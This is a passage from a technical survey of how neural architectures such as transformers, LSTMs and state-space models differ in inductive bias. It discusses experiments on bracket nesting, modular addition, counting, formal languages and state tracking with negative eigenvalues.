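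The training set held 200,000 different strings of 2 to 40 brackets. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. Each network went through the set five times. The OOD set held 1,000 strings with equal counts and improper nesting. Li and colleagues scored it by the NESTED rule, so the right answer was always "false". A network therefore scores 100% if it follows NESTED and 0% if it follows EQUAL-COUNT.

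### What the networks learned

Li and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They used three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small (one of the three was zero). For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 networks, from five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data, or 270 transformers in all. They compared these with LSTMs of about 250,000 parameters, but don't give the number of LSTM runs.

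All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. On the OOD strings, every LSTM scored above 60%. The transformers' scores had one peak near 0% and a smaller one near 90%, and 24.4% of the transformers scored exactly 0%, so they had learned EQUAL-COUNT perfectly. Networks with nearly the same accuracy in distribution range from 0% to 100% on the OOD strings, so the uniform-gap explanation fails on this shift. It fails even among the transformers alone, so the result doesn't yet show that the choice between LSTM and transformer explains the differences in OOD scores.

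Much of the spread comes from depth.

| Transformer layers | Parameters | Networks | Exactly 0% OOD | At least 90% OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 103,000 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 153,000 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

A transformer's design may explain this. It gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket. With one layer, attention at that marker can only combine the raw brackets, and a plain average of them gives the final balance. Checking NESTED also requires the balance at every earlier position. A two-layer network can compute those balances in its first layer and search them for negative values in its second. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that separate positions with a negative balance from the rest, and found none in the first layer of any network. An LSTM gets the balance after every bracket by keeping a running count.

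Without the one-layer networks, the share of transformers that learned EQUAL-COUNT perfectly falls from 24.4% to 2.8% (5 of 180), so the overall figure depends on how many one-layer networks the experimenters chose to train. The comparison with LSTMs still supports a difference in bias, because 20 of the three-layer transformers scored below 10% and no LSTM scored below 60%.

The models also differed in parameter count. Each transformer layer adds about 50,000 parameters, so a transformer as large as the LSTMs would have about five layers, and the experiment didn't include one. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the architectures, since the two-layer transformers favoured NESTED more than the larger three-layer ones did. If that trend continued, matching the sizes would widen the gap.

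The scores also need careful interpretation because more than two rules fit the training data. Eighteen of the one-layer transformers, all trained without weight decay, classified OOD strings by their first bracket alone. They scored about 55%, the share of OOD strings that begin with a closing bracket. Li and colleagues attribute this behaviour to a remnant of early training that the finished network suppresses on familiar strings. A simpler description is that these networks label a string true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and begins with an opening one. That rule is correct on every training string. So is a rule that also requires the last bracket to be a closing one, which would score about 81% on strings of length 20 without checking the nesting in between.

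An LSTM score above 60% therefore rules out EQUAL-COUNT, but it doesn't show that the network learned NESTED. Li and colleagues call LSTMs "intrinsically hierarchical", which is a stronger claim than that threshold supports. Twenty-eight transformers reached 90%, but only three rejected every out-of-distribution string.

### When the same architecture learns different rules

Changing only the starting weights or only the data order moved out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 points in the most extreme cases, while in-distribution accuracy stayed the same. An architecture's bias is therefore a probability distribution over solutions, and each training run samples one.

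A second experiment by Li and colleagues gives a cleaner estimate of such a probability. They studied 79 transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in random seed. As before, the training sentences fit two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules give the same question for "The bird will chase the cat that can sing", because "will" is both the first auxiliary and the main clause's. For "The bird that can sing will fly", moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the bird that sing will fly?" and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the bird that can sing fly?"

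All 79 networks were perfect in distribution. The published figures imply that 53 of them favoured the main-clause rule on the out-of-distribution sentences and 26 favoured the first-auxiliary rule. The estimated probability of the main-clause rule is therefore 67%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Two networks drawn at random from this group would favour different rules about 44% of the time, so someone comparing one of them with one network of another design could easily mistake such a disagreement for an effect of architecture. Even with 15 runs per design, the difference in this probability between two designs would have a standard error of up to 18 points.

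The probability also depends on training choices. Weight decay made EQUAL-COUNT more common in one-layer and three-layer transformers, but it made NESTED more common in two-layer ones. With two layers and the strongest weight decay, all the networks learned NESTED or something close to it. The number of heads had no significant effect. Networks that learned NESTED often did so long after they had fit the training distribution, so stopping every run as soon as in-distribution accuracy levels off could give a different estimate of an architecture's bias.

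Whether a network's rule can be predicted before the OOD test matters for the distinct-bias explanation. Li and colleagues tried to predict which bracket transformers would follow NESTED. They measured success by the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen NESTED network above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing scores 0.5. A predictor given only depth, number of heads and weight decay scored 0.95 on new networks with familiar settings, but 0.54 on an unseen combination of depth and weight decay. Design choices therefore had strong effects here, but their effects in a new setting could not be predicted from those in the old ones.

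Predictions based on attention patterns carried over better to new settings. Networks were classed as likely to follow NESTED if they had a head that tracked negative balances on familiar strings. This classification scored 0.85 on familiar settings and 0.73 on new ones. The pattern is useful for prediction, but it isn't always part of the mechanism: in networks with one common type of tracking head, replacing attention with a uniform average made OOD behaviour more like NESTED.

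### Earlier experiments on hierarchical rules

The question-formation task comes from McCoy, Frank and Linzen's *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020). They compared several recurrent designs with networks whose connections follow the sentence's grammatical tree. Every architectural choice they examined affected how networks generalised, and LSTMs behaved differently from a closely related gated design. Only the tree-shaped networks consistently favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks, question formation and changing a verb's tense.

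Li and colleagues cite this work among findings that recurrent networks favour hierarchy, but its conclusion is narrower. The difference may come from the brackets. With only one kind of bracket, a recurrent network can check nesting by keeping a count that must not go below zero, without representing a tree. The LSTMs' preference on bracket strings could therefore be for running counts. If so, there is no reason to expect the same preference on English sentences.

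In *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020) tested whether distillation can pass one architecture's way of generalising to another. In distillation, a trained network (the teacher) labels examples with its output probabilities, and a second network (the student) trains to reproduce them. The researchers used LSTMs as teachers for transformers, and convolutional networks as teachers for fully connected ones. The students took on part of their teachers' way of generalising.

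If a transformer distilled from an LSTM generalises like its teacher, then the transformer can represent that solution and training can reach it. Training on the ordinary labels just did not favour that solution over the others. A student that fails even with the teacher's probabilities may be unable to represent the solution, or its training may be unable to find it. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than plain labels, because a label of 0.93 on one string and 0.99 on another can reflect the rule behind them. A successful transfer therefore shows that more informative targets can overcome the student's bias, but it doesn't show that the student has acquired the teacher's bias for use on a new task.

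Transformers with two or three layers already reach solutions close to NESTED on the bracket strings without a teacher, so they have enough capacity. Using an LSTM as the teacher would test whether its probabilities on strings where the two rules agree are enough to raise the share of students that learn NESTED.

### The same functions from different starting points

Studying networks before training is another way to separate bias from capacity. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues found that transformers with random weights are more biased than recurrent networks towards low-sensitivity functions, whose output rarely changes when one input symbol changes. During training on yes/no tasks, both transformers and LSTMs learned low-sensitivity functions first.

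NESTED is the simpler of the two bracket rules by this measure. Reversing any one bracket in an OOD string makes the counts unequal, so EQUAL-COUNT's output changes from true to false, while NESTED's stays false. Averaged over all strings of length 20, the sensitivity of NESTED is one eleventh that of EQUAL-COUNT. A preference for low sensitivity would explain why two-layer transformers lean towards NESTED, but not why weight decay pushes three-layer transformers towards EQUAL-COUNT. Simplicity in this sense is therefore at most one of the factors that determine which rule a network learns.

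Pari, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Bias in Attention*, hold the set of available functions fixed and change only where training starts. Their attention layers first rescale queries and keys to length one, and then compute a score for each item i:

s_i = g q̂ · k̂_i

The multiplier g is a positive number that the network learns. Softmax attention turns these scores into weights as in a standard transformer. Linear attention only divides them by the number of items n, so its output is:

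(1/n) Σ_i s_i v_i

Suppose one item matches the query perfectly, one is unrelated to it and one is opposite to it. With g = 1, the scores are 1, 0 and −1. Linear attention gives their values weights of 0.33, 0 and −0.33, and softmax gives them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With g = 5, softmax puts 99% of the weight on the matching item, which amounts to looking it up. The linear weights only grow by a factor of five, and the opposite item's weight is still as large as the matching item's, with its sign reversed.

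In the experiments, softmax did better at lookup, while linear attention did better at in-context regression, where a network must predict a number for a new input from example pairs in the same context. Pari and colleagues then replaced both with a polynomial in the scores whose coefficients the network learns. The polynomial can reproduce linear attention exactly and approximate softmax. When it started as linear attention, it came close to the better fixed design on each task. On regression, it did better from that start than when it started as an approximation to softmax, although both versions could represent the same functions.

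Capacity can't explain that difference, so some of the apparent effect of architecture when comparing softmax with linear attention may come from the function each network computes at the start of training. Polynomial attention also shows that a designer can weaken one preference without losing the ability to learn the other kind of solution. However, these experiments tested how well networks learn tasks, not how the two starting points would compare under a shift in the data.

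The usual preference for simple functions is not always useful either. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) build on evidence that this preference comes from ReLU, a standard non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. They found several tasks where the preference was inadequate and a non-linear function learned for the task worked better.

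### Fitting one network to many small datasets

The bracket experiment shows which of the experimenter's chosen rules a network tends to learn. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test, the inductive bias probe. Each input has a true underlying state, such as the position of the game pieces after a series of moves, and the probe tests whether a network treats inputs with the same state alike when it learns something new.

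The simplest of their settings, the lattice, is a line of up to five positions. An input is a series of moves (left, right or stay) from position 1. The series "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they have the same state. The probe proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next move in many valid series.
2. Assign 0 or 1 to each state at random, and label 100 inputs accordingly.
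3. Train a copy of the network further on those 100 examples, and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random labels, for 100 datasets in all.

Write m_D(x) for the prediction on input x after training on dataset D, and φ(x) for the state. The two metrics are:

R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures whether a network gives the same answer to inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether its predictions distinguish inputs in different states. Both are needed because a network that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale the metrics so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

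They applied the probe to five architectures on the five-position lattice and on the board game Othello, where the state is the whole 8 × 8 board and the input is the list of moves. Their Othello openings all contained the same moves in different orders, so a network could not do well just by checking which moves two games had in common. Each cell below gives the score for a network that started from random weights, then the score for one that had first learned to predict moves. Mamba-2 is a later version of Mamba.

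| Architecture | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RNN | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

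On the lattice, all five pretrained architectures chose a legal next move every time, so ordinary accuracy does not distinguish them. The pretrained transformer had the lowest score on both metrics and the LSTM the highest. The gap of 0.30 between them on R-IB is about ten times the uncertainty in either score. The transformer also scored lower than the others on smaller lattices, although all the networks did well when there were few positions.

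The order changes on Othello. The pretrained transformer had the highest R-IB, though its lead over Mamba is within the noise, and the LSTM had the lowest score on both metrics. Vafa and colleagues also combine the two metrics into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). The LSTM ranks first by that ratio on the lattice (9.9) and last on Othello (1.4), so the rankings can't be explained by some architectures being uniformly better learners than others.

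Design is a plausible but post hoc explanation for these results. A position on a line is a single value that each move changes by at most one, which suits a recurrent update, while an Othello move can flip pieces all over the board. The models also differed in depth. The LSTM had two layers for the lattice and six for Othello, the transformer had 12 and the Mamba models had 24. With random weights, before any training to predict moves, the transformer already had an R-IB of 0.71 on Othello, so its high score there did not come from what it learned about the game.

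Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more pieces. Networks with better scores on the probe generally learned to answer these questions better.

All five architectures shared some failures. The networks were more likely to give the same answer for two different states if those states allowed the same next moves. On a five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, so a network that has learned mainly to predict legal moves is less likely to distinguish them. Since all five architectures had this tendency, it probably comes from the training objective, and changing the architecture is unlikely to fix it.

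## Tracking a changing state: how many examples recurrent networks and transformers need

The lattice in the inductive bias probe is a simple state-tracking task, because a network has to keep track of a position through a series of moves. But the probe's scores don't measure how much data each architecture needs to learn the updates. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this on tasks in which every update follows a known rule.

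### The tasks and the answer formats

In the main task, a network reads a sequence of whole numbers from 0 to m − 1 and outputs their sum modulo m, the remainder after dividing the sum by m. The state to track is the running remainder. When m = 2, the task is parity.

In another task, each item is one of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and the network reports the combined rearrangement. The order of the items matters. Swapping the first two objects of ABCDE and then moving the first object to the end gives ACDEB, while the same operations in the opposite order give CBDEA. Order doesn't matter for addition, so a network could in principle compute the sum from how often each number occurs, without following the updates one at a time.

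The networks had to answer in one of three formats. The paper's example is the sequence 2 1 0 3 4 with m = 5, which gives the running remainders 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0.

| Format | Name in the paper | What the network must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Outcome supervision | 0, after the whole sequence |
| Steps after the input | Chain of thought | 2 3 3 1 0, after the whole sequence |
| Label at each item | Aligned chain of thought | 2 at the item 2, 3 at the item 1, 3 at the item 0, 1 at the item 3, 0 at the item 4 |

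When the steps come after the input, the network receives the correct earlier remainders as it predicts the next one, in both training and validation. So a mistake at one step doesn't affect later ones.

### Finding the smallest sufficient training set

The measure of data needs is N*, the size of the smallest training set from which a network learns the task:

N* = min { N : min_φ L_val(φ; D_N) ≤ 10⁻⁴ }

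D_N is a training set of N different sequences, and L_val is the loss on other sequences from the same source. Each φ is one of the 15 combinations of learning rate and random seed. A training set is sufficient if at least one of these combinations gets the validation loss down to 0.0001.

The search starts from the largest possible training set and repeatedly divides its size by 1,000 until training fails. It then keeps trying the midpoint between the largest size that failed and the smallest that worked, testing at most 20 sizes in all. If 500 examples fail and 1,000 work, the next size is 750. Each run lasts at most 250,000 updates of 64 examples, so no network could use more than 16 million examples. Repeating the search for every combination of task, format and architecture took Ebrahimi and colleagues more than 200,000 training runs.

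They compared a six-layer transformer modelled on GPT-2 with a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer dense SSM, a linear recurrent network with a full matrix for each possible input.

### The ranking reverses with the answer format

These are the values of N* for addition modulo 5, with lengths drawn evenly from 2 to 20:

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | not learned | 1,000 |
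| Steps after the input | 1,700 | 68,100 | not learned |
| Label at each item | 2 million | 80 | 10 |

Which network needs fewer examples depends on the format of the training data, even when the underlying sums are the same. The transformer needs about 25,000 times as many examples as the LSTM when each item has a label, but the LSTM needs 40 times as many as the transformer when the steps come after the input.

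Labels at each item suit a network that updates a state, because the correct update depends only on the current remainder and the next number. When m = 5, there are 25 such combinations, and seeing them all takes about 95 random draws on average. Ten sequences with an average length of 11 contain about 110 labelled items, so the dense SSM needs roughly enough data to see each update once. The LSTM needs more, but its 80 sequences are still very few compared with the 95 trillion possible sequences of length 20.

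The transformer gets the same labels but can't easily use them this way. It produces all the answers in parallel and can't read its own earlier answers, so at each position it has to work out the remainder from the raw numbers within six layers. Longer sequences make this harder, but they give the LSTM more examples of the same update. When every sequence had the same length, increasing that length from 5 to 30 raised the transformer's N* from 528 to 20,800, while the LSTM's fell from 95 to 31.

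Writing the steps after the input turns the task into lookup. To produce the next remainder, the transformer needs the previous remainder, which is the latest token in its context, and one number from the input. Attention can fetch both. A recurrent network reads the whole input before it writes any steps, so it must store enough to reconstruct all 20 remainders, or about 46 bits. When there is a label at each item instead, it needs to store only the current remainder, about 2.3 bits. The larger memory requirement is consistent with the LSTM's poor result and the dense SSM's failure.

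The failures in the final-answer format occurred because training without the intermediate labels didn't find solutions that the models have the capacity to represent. A transformer or an LSTM that has learned to label each item can already compute the final answer, which is the label at the last item.

### How much short sequences help with long ones

A network that learns one reusable update should be able to learn it from sequences of any length. Ebrahimi and colleagues test this with the sharing factor, κ:

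κ = (N*₂ + N*₃ + … + N*_L) / N*_joint

N*_n is the number of examples a network needs when trained only on sequences of length n, and N*_joint is the number it needs to learn all lengths up to L together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that separate networks need 40, 80, 120 and 160 examples for lengths 2 to 5, 400 in total. If one network can learn all four lengths from 100 examples, κ is 400/100 = 4. If it needs 400, κ is 1 and training on the lengths together saves no examples. If it needs 800, κ is 0.5 and combining the lengths makes learning harder.

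The measured factors for addition modulo 5, over lengths up to 10, are:

| Format | Transformer | LSTM | Dense SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.82 | 21.09 | 35.13 |
| Steps after the input | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Label at each item | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |

The transformer's 0.82 must come from very short sequences, since it didn't learn the final-answer format at all for lengths up to 10. The patterns were similar on the rearrangement task. Mamba, which Ebrahimi and colleagues added for this part of the study, also learned largely separate solutions on that task, though less so than the transformer. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* proves that a single-layer SSM of one common type can't represent the task.

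There are nine lengths from 2 to 10, so κ would be 9 if every length needed the same number of examples and one set of that size were enough for all of them. The LSTM's κ of 21, the largest, is higher because sequences of length 10 are very hard to learn from final answers without shorter sequences. The LSTM needed 5,900 examples when trained only on length 10, against 707 for a mixture of lengths. Short sequences evidently help training find a solution that it rarely finds from long ones alone, so κ measures this help as well as the reuse of an update.

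Ebrahimi and colleagues interpret the transformer's 0.28 as interference between solutions for different lengths that compete for the network's capacity. Another explanation is that the transformer has to look in a different place for each length. When it writes its steps after the input, the next number it needs is the same distance back throughout a sequence, but that distance depends on the sequence's length. A network that only sees length 10 can learn one fixed distance, which may be why about 30 examples are enough. A network that sees mixed lengths has to learn how the distance changes. If so, the transformer may share the addition step across lengths but not the lookup.

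### From in-distribution data needs to longer sequences

N* is an in-distribution measure, so by itself it doesn't show how accurate a model is OOD. But one version of the experiment comes close to an OOD test. Its training set includes all the two-item sequences before any three-item ones, and so on, so a small training set contains only short sequences.

To learn parity for all lengths up to 10, the transformer needed 913 strings with final answers only, 856 with a label at each bit and 824 with the steps after the input. There are 1,020 strings of two to nine bits, and reserving a fifth for validation leaves 816, so in every format the transformer's training set had to include some strings of length 10. The same was true of the LSTM with the steps after the input, where it needed 843 strings. With a label at each bit, the LSTM needed only seven strings for lengths up to 10 and eight for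 lengths up to 30, and none of those eight can have been longer than three bits.

The same happens modulo 5. In both formats with intermediate results, the transformer needed about 2.4 million examples, close to the total number of possible sequences of two to nine items (2,441,400). The LSTM with a label at each item needed 148 examples, all of four items or fewer. The transformer's figures only make sense if the validation set covers the longest sequences, so the LSTM was generalising from very short sequences to much longer ones.

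Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested networks on sequences twice as long as any in training, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When trained with a label at each item, the LSTM scored 1.00 for every modulus up to 20, and the dense SSM scored 1.00 or nearly that throughout. When trained with the steps after the input, both scored about 0. The transformer scored between 0 and 0.04 when trained on final answers only. Across architectures and formats, success on longer sequences was associated with a high sharing factor, and failure with a factor around or below 1.

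The link between sharing and length generalisation rests on few independent cases, because only the two recurrent designs, the LSTM and the dense SSM, ever had high factors. The best evidence is that these designs lost both sharing and length generalisation when the steps came after the input, so the two properties vary together within an architecture as well as between architectures.

Generalisation to longer sequences also depends on the lengths in the training data. When trained with final answers only, the dense SSM learned addition modulo 5 from sequences of exactly ten items, but was at chance on 20 items. After training on mixed lengths up to 10, it scored 1.00 on 20 items. A recurrent design makes a reusable update easy to learn, but a network trained on a single length can still learn a solution that works only at that length.

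### Other explanations for the difference in N*

Parameter count is unlikely to be the cause, because the two models have about the same number of weights. A standard transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, so six layers of width 256 have about 4.7 million. An LSTM layer with inputs and states of width d has about 8d², which is also about 4.7 million at width 768. The models do differ in depth, as the transformer has six layers and the LSTM has one.

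The appendix has results for smaller networks. A two-layer transformer needed 1,800 examples in the table's setting with the steps after the input, and never learned the task with a label at each item. An LSTM of width 256, whose layer has about a ninth as many weights as the larger LSTM's, needed 68,100 examples in the first setting and 70 in the second. The reversal therefore holds across large changes in size and depth. Ebrahimi and colleagues also repeated the sharing test with transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia, which encode positions by relative distance, and found similar patterns. The sharing result is therefore less likely to be specific to GPT-2, but the lookup explanation for the factor of 0.28 isn't ruled out, because the relative distance to the needed number also changes with the sequence's length.

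One lucky run can lower N*, and the search assumes that a larger training set never does worse than a smaller one. Some results suggest that N* is considerably noisy. For the LSTM with steps after the input and lengths up to 10, N* was 544,400 for the modulo-10 task but only 67,000 for the modulo-15 task, which should be harder. A severalfold difference in N* is therefore weak evidence. A factor of 25,000 is far larger than this noise, and a factor of 40 probably is too.

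"Not learned" means that none of the 15 configurations worked within 250,000 updates, so the obstacle could be optimisation rather than the amount of data.

The biggest limitation is that the tasks are artificial. They have a small set of exact states, random inputs and nothing irrelevant to ignore, which is ideal for a network that applies the same update repeatedly. The experiment shows that the architectures have different inductive biases and that these can greatly affect how much data they need, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary text or an agent's work requires this kind of update.

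### Counting past the training range

In addition modulo m, longer sequences have the same possible answers as short ones. Ordinary counting is harder in this respect, because the answer for a longer sequence can be a number that was never the right answer in training. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether networks trained to count up to 50 items could count from 51 to 100. They use "inductive counting" to mean learning that adding one item always moves the count to the next number word.

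Adding the list of number words to the training data didn't help. Transformers reproduced the list perfectly but still scored 0% on the longer counts. Chang and Bisk therefore varied the starting number. Given 45 followed by three items, for example, a network should output 45, 46, 47, 48. Training can then cover every number word up to 100 without showing more than 50 items.

They also tested counting modulo 10 and selective counting, in which each item's label is the number of items of its kind so far. For selective counting, the test sequences were longer than the training sequences, but the counts were no higher than in training. The table gives the accuracy of four-layer transformers on the longer sequences for each positional encoding.

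| Positional encoding | Shifted start | Modulo 10 | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 11.8% | 100% |
| Fixed sine waves | 48.6% | 100% | 100% |
| A learned vector for each position | 51.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotary (relative distance) | 98.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% |
| A single number for each position | 83.8% | 12.1% | 98.2% |

Nearly all of these networks scored at least 99% in distribution, but those with rotary encoding or no positional encoding were close to chance on counting modulo 10. On that task, the networks that encoded position with sine waves and those that used a single number for each position both scored 100% in distribution. On longer sequences, one kind scored 100% and the other 12.1%, so no single curve relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on longer sequences can fit both. The difference comes from the positional encoding, since the rest of the transformer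 was unchanged.

Chang and Bisk trace the failure on counting modulo 10 to the attention formula. The items in that task are identical, so they all have the same value vector v. Because attention weights add up to one, the output is Σ_j a_ij v = v, whatever the weights are. Rotary encoding changes only the weights, so it can't make one position's output differ from another's. A distinctive first item, such as the starting number, removes the problem. When attention averages evenly over n items, that item gets a weight of about 1/n, and later layers can recover n from that.

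According to Chang and Bisk, the successful transformers count by finding the first item and subtracting its position from the current one, modulo 10. They don't appear to add one at each step. Positions were numbered from a random starting point during training, so the networks had already seen the position codes that the longer sequences used. This method works for those lengths, but even longer sequences would need more trained codes. The rotary transformer, which had the best result on shifted starts, failed when the test sequences were four times as long as those in training.

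One-layer LSTMs generalised perfectly on every version of the task, and simple recurrent networks did so on all but selective counting, where they fell slightly short. None of the three newer recurrent designs that Chang and Bisk tested, including Mamba, generalised on every version. Each architecture's score is the best of five seeds, taken at the point in training when the network did best. The scores therefore show how well a trained network can generalise, but are little guide to how well it usually does.

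Earlier evidence also suggests that LSTMs have a strong bias towards counting. In *What they do when in doubt* (2020), LSTM-based networks learned to count from a single training example. But in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, LSTMs failed to count correctly on sequences much longer than those in training.

A small leak in the LSTM's memory could produce both results. If the gate that preserves the memory has a value of 0.999, 95% of an item's contribution remains after 50 steps but only 37% after 1,000. Parity is less vulnerable because a non-linear network can push its state back to one of two values at every step, whereas an unlimited count has no small set of values to return to.

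### Recognising formal languages

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) compared architectures on a wider range of tasks in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to recognise 18 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, and a recogniser accepts the strings in the set and rejects all others. All the networks had five layers and about 64,000 parameters, so neither size nor depth can explain the differences in their performance.

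Each language had 10,000 training strings of up to 40 symbols, half of them in the language. Many of the others were strings from the language with a few random edits, so that superficial cues would not be enough to tell them apart. The test strings had up to 500 symbols.

Butoi and colleagues tried to measure separately what training usually finds and what it can find. For the first, they averaged the test accuracy of ten runs, using validation strings of up to 40 symbols. For the second, they took the best of 40 runs and allowed validation strings of up to 80 symbols. The validation set affects the outcome because it determines when the learning rate changes, when training stops and which version of the network is kept. Each cell below gives the scores for the transformer, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM, in that order, where guessing would score 0.50.

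| Strings to accept | Mean of ten runs | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| An odd number of ones | 0.56 / 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Correct sums modulo 5 | 0.69 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Nested brackets of two kinds, at most three deep | 0.70 / 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 1.00 / 0.98 |
| The same first and last symbol | 0.99 / 0.60 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| A one as the first symbol | 0.98 / 0.80 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
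| More ones than zeros | 0.97 / 0.90 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.95 / 1.00 |

The transformer had the highest mean on the last three languages in the table and the lowest on the other 15. Its known preference for low-sensitivity functions predicts much of this difference. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, while the fourth language depends only on the first and last symbols and the fifth only on the first.

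But the transformer's advantages are less certain than its deficits, because its lead over the LSTM on the last two languages is within the variation between runs. The scores also mix strings of familiar lengths with longer ones, though most are longer. Transformers sometimes fail to fit even the training data for parity, so without separate in-distribution scores, the parity result could still fit a shared curve.

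An architecture with a low average score can still learn a solution in some runs, as the best-of-40 column shows. Simple recurrent networks averaged only 0.60 on strings with matching first and last symbols, but at least one was perfect. Butoi and colleagues call these best scores a measure of "expressivity", but failure in 40 runs doesn't prove that an architecture can't represent a solution. For example, Yao and colleagues had shown in 2021 how a transformer can recognise the bracket language, yet the best trained one reached only 0.82. The gap between the two columns is also hard to interpret, because they differ in the length of the validation strings as well as in whether they report an average or a maximum.

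The answer format may also matter. In 2023, Delétang and colleagues had networks produce output strings instead of accepting or rejecting. Recurrent networks excelled on the task with matching first and last symbols and transformers struggled, the reverse of what Butoi and colleagues found. The format may not be the only reason for the reversal, because Butoi and colleagues' recurrent networks also had more layers and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

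## State-space models on sequences longer than those in training

Ebrahimi and colleagues' dense SSM generalised to longer sequences, while Mamba learned largely separate solutions for different lengths. A likely reason is the transition matrix, the A in h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t, which determines how a new item changes the old state. The dense SSM does not restrict this matrix. Mamba's matrix is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state separately, by a value between 0 and 1.

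### Why parity needs a negative multiplier

The smallest possible model has a single number as its state and no added term:

h_t = a(x_t) h_{t−1}

Each item x_t is 0 or 1 and multiplies the state by a(x_t). To track parity, the state needs one value when the number of ones so far is even and another when it is odd. A 0 must leave both values unchanged, so a(0) = 1. A 1 must turn each value into the other, so two ones in a row must restore the original value, which means a(1)² = 1. Since a(1) = 1 would never change the state, a(1) must be −1.

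Starting from h = 1, the string 1, 0, 1, 1 gives:

| Item | Multiplier | New state | Ones so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 (odd) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (odd) |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 (even) |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 (odd) |

If a(1) were 0.5 instead, the states would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. On short strings, a later layer could learn which of these values mean "odd". But the values keep shrinking towards zero until a computer with limited precision can't tell them apart.

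Adding a term for the current item, as Mamba does, doesn't help. On a string of ones, the update is h_t = a h_{t−1} + b, so each change in the state is a times the change before it:

h_{t+1} − h_t = a (h_t − h_{t−1})

If a is not negative, the changes in the state never reverse direction, whereas the answer to parity has to alternate. With a = b = 1, the state counts the ones, and the output layer has to determine whether the count is odd. A network can memorise which counts in its training data are odd, but this doesn't give it a rule for larger counts.

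*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that SSMs without negative multipliers can't compute parity at every length with finite precision. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the result to non-diagonal matrices. Their condition replaces the multipliers with eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors in particular directions. To compute parity, at least one layer must have a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. The matrix in the dense solution to parity, which swaps the two entries of the state, meets this condition because its eigenvalues are 1 and −1.

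Grazzi and colleagues then modified Mamba by replacing each multiplier s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. They trained on sequences of 3 to 40 items and tested on 40 to 256, with scores scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On parity, the best score from three runs rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The equivalent change to DeltaNet, a relative of the Gated DeltaNet layers in Olmo Hybrid, raised its score from 0.02 to 1.00. Olmo Hybrid's update has a factor of 2 for the same reason. The change adds no weights or computation, so the wider range of the multipliers very probably caused the improvement.

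### Diagonal and dense matrices

Some kinds of state tracking need more than negative multipliers. To count modulo 3, a state must return to its starting value after three steps. A single multiplier would therefore need a³ = 1, and the only real solution is a = 1, which never changes the state. A 2 × 2 block can count modulo 3 by rotating part of the state through 120 degrees at each step. This may be why negative values raised Mamba's score on modular arithmetic only from 0.10 to 0.24, but raised the score of DeltaNet, whose matrices are not diagonal, from 0.31 to 0.97.

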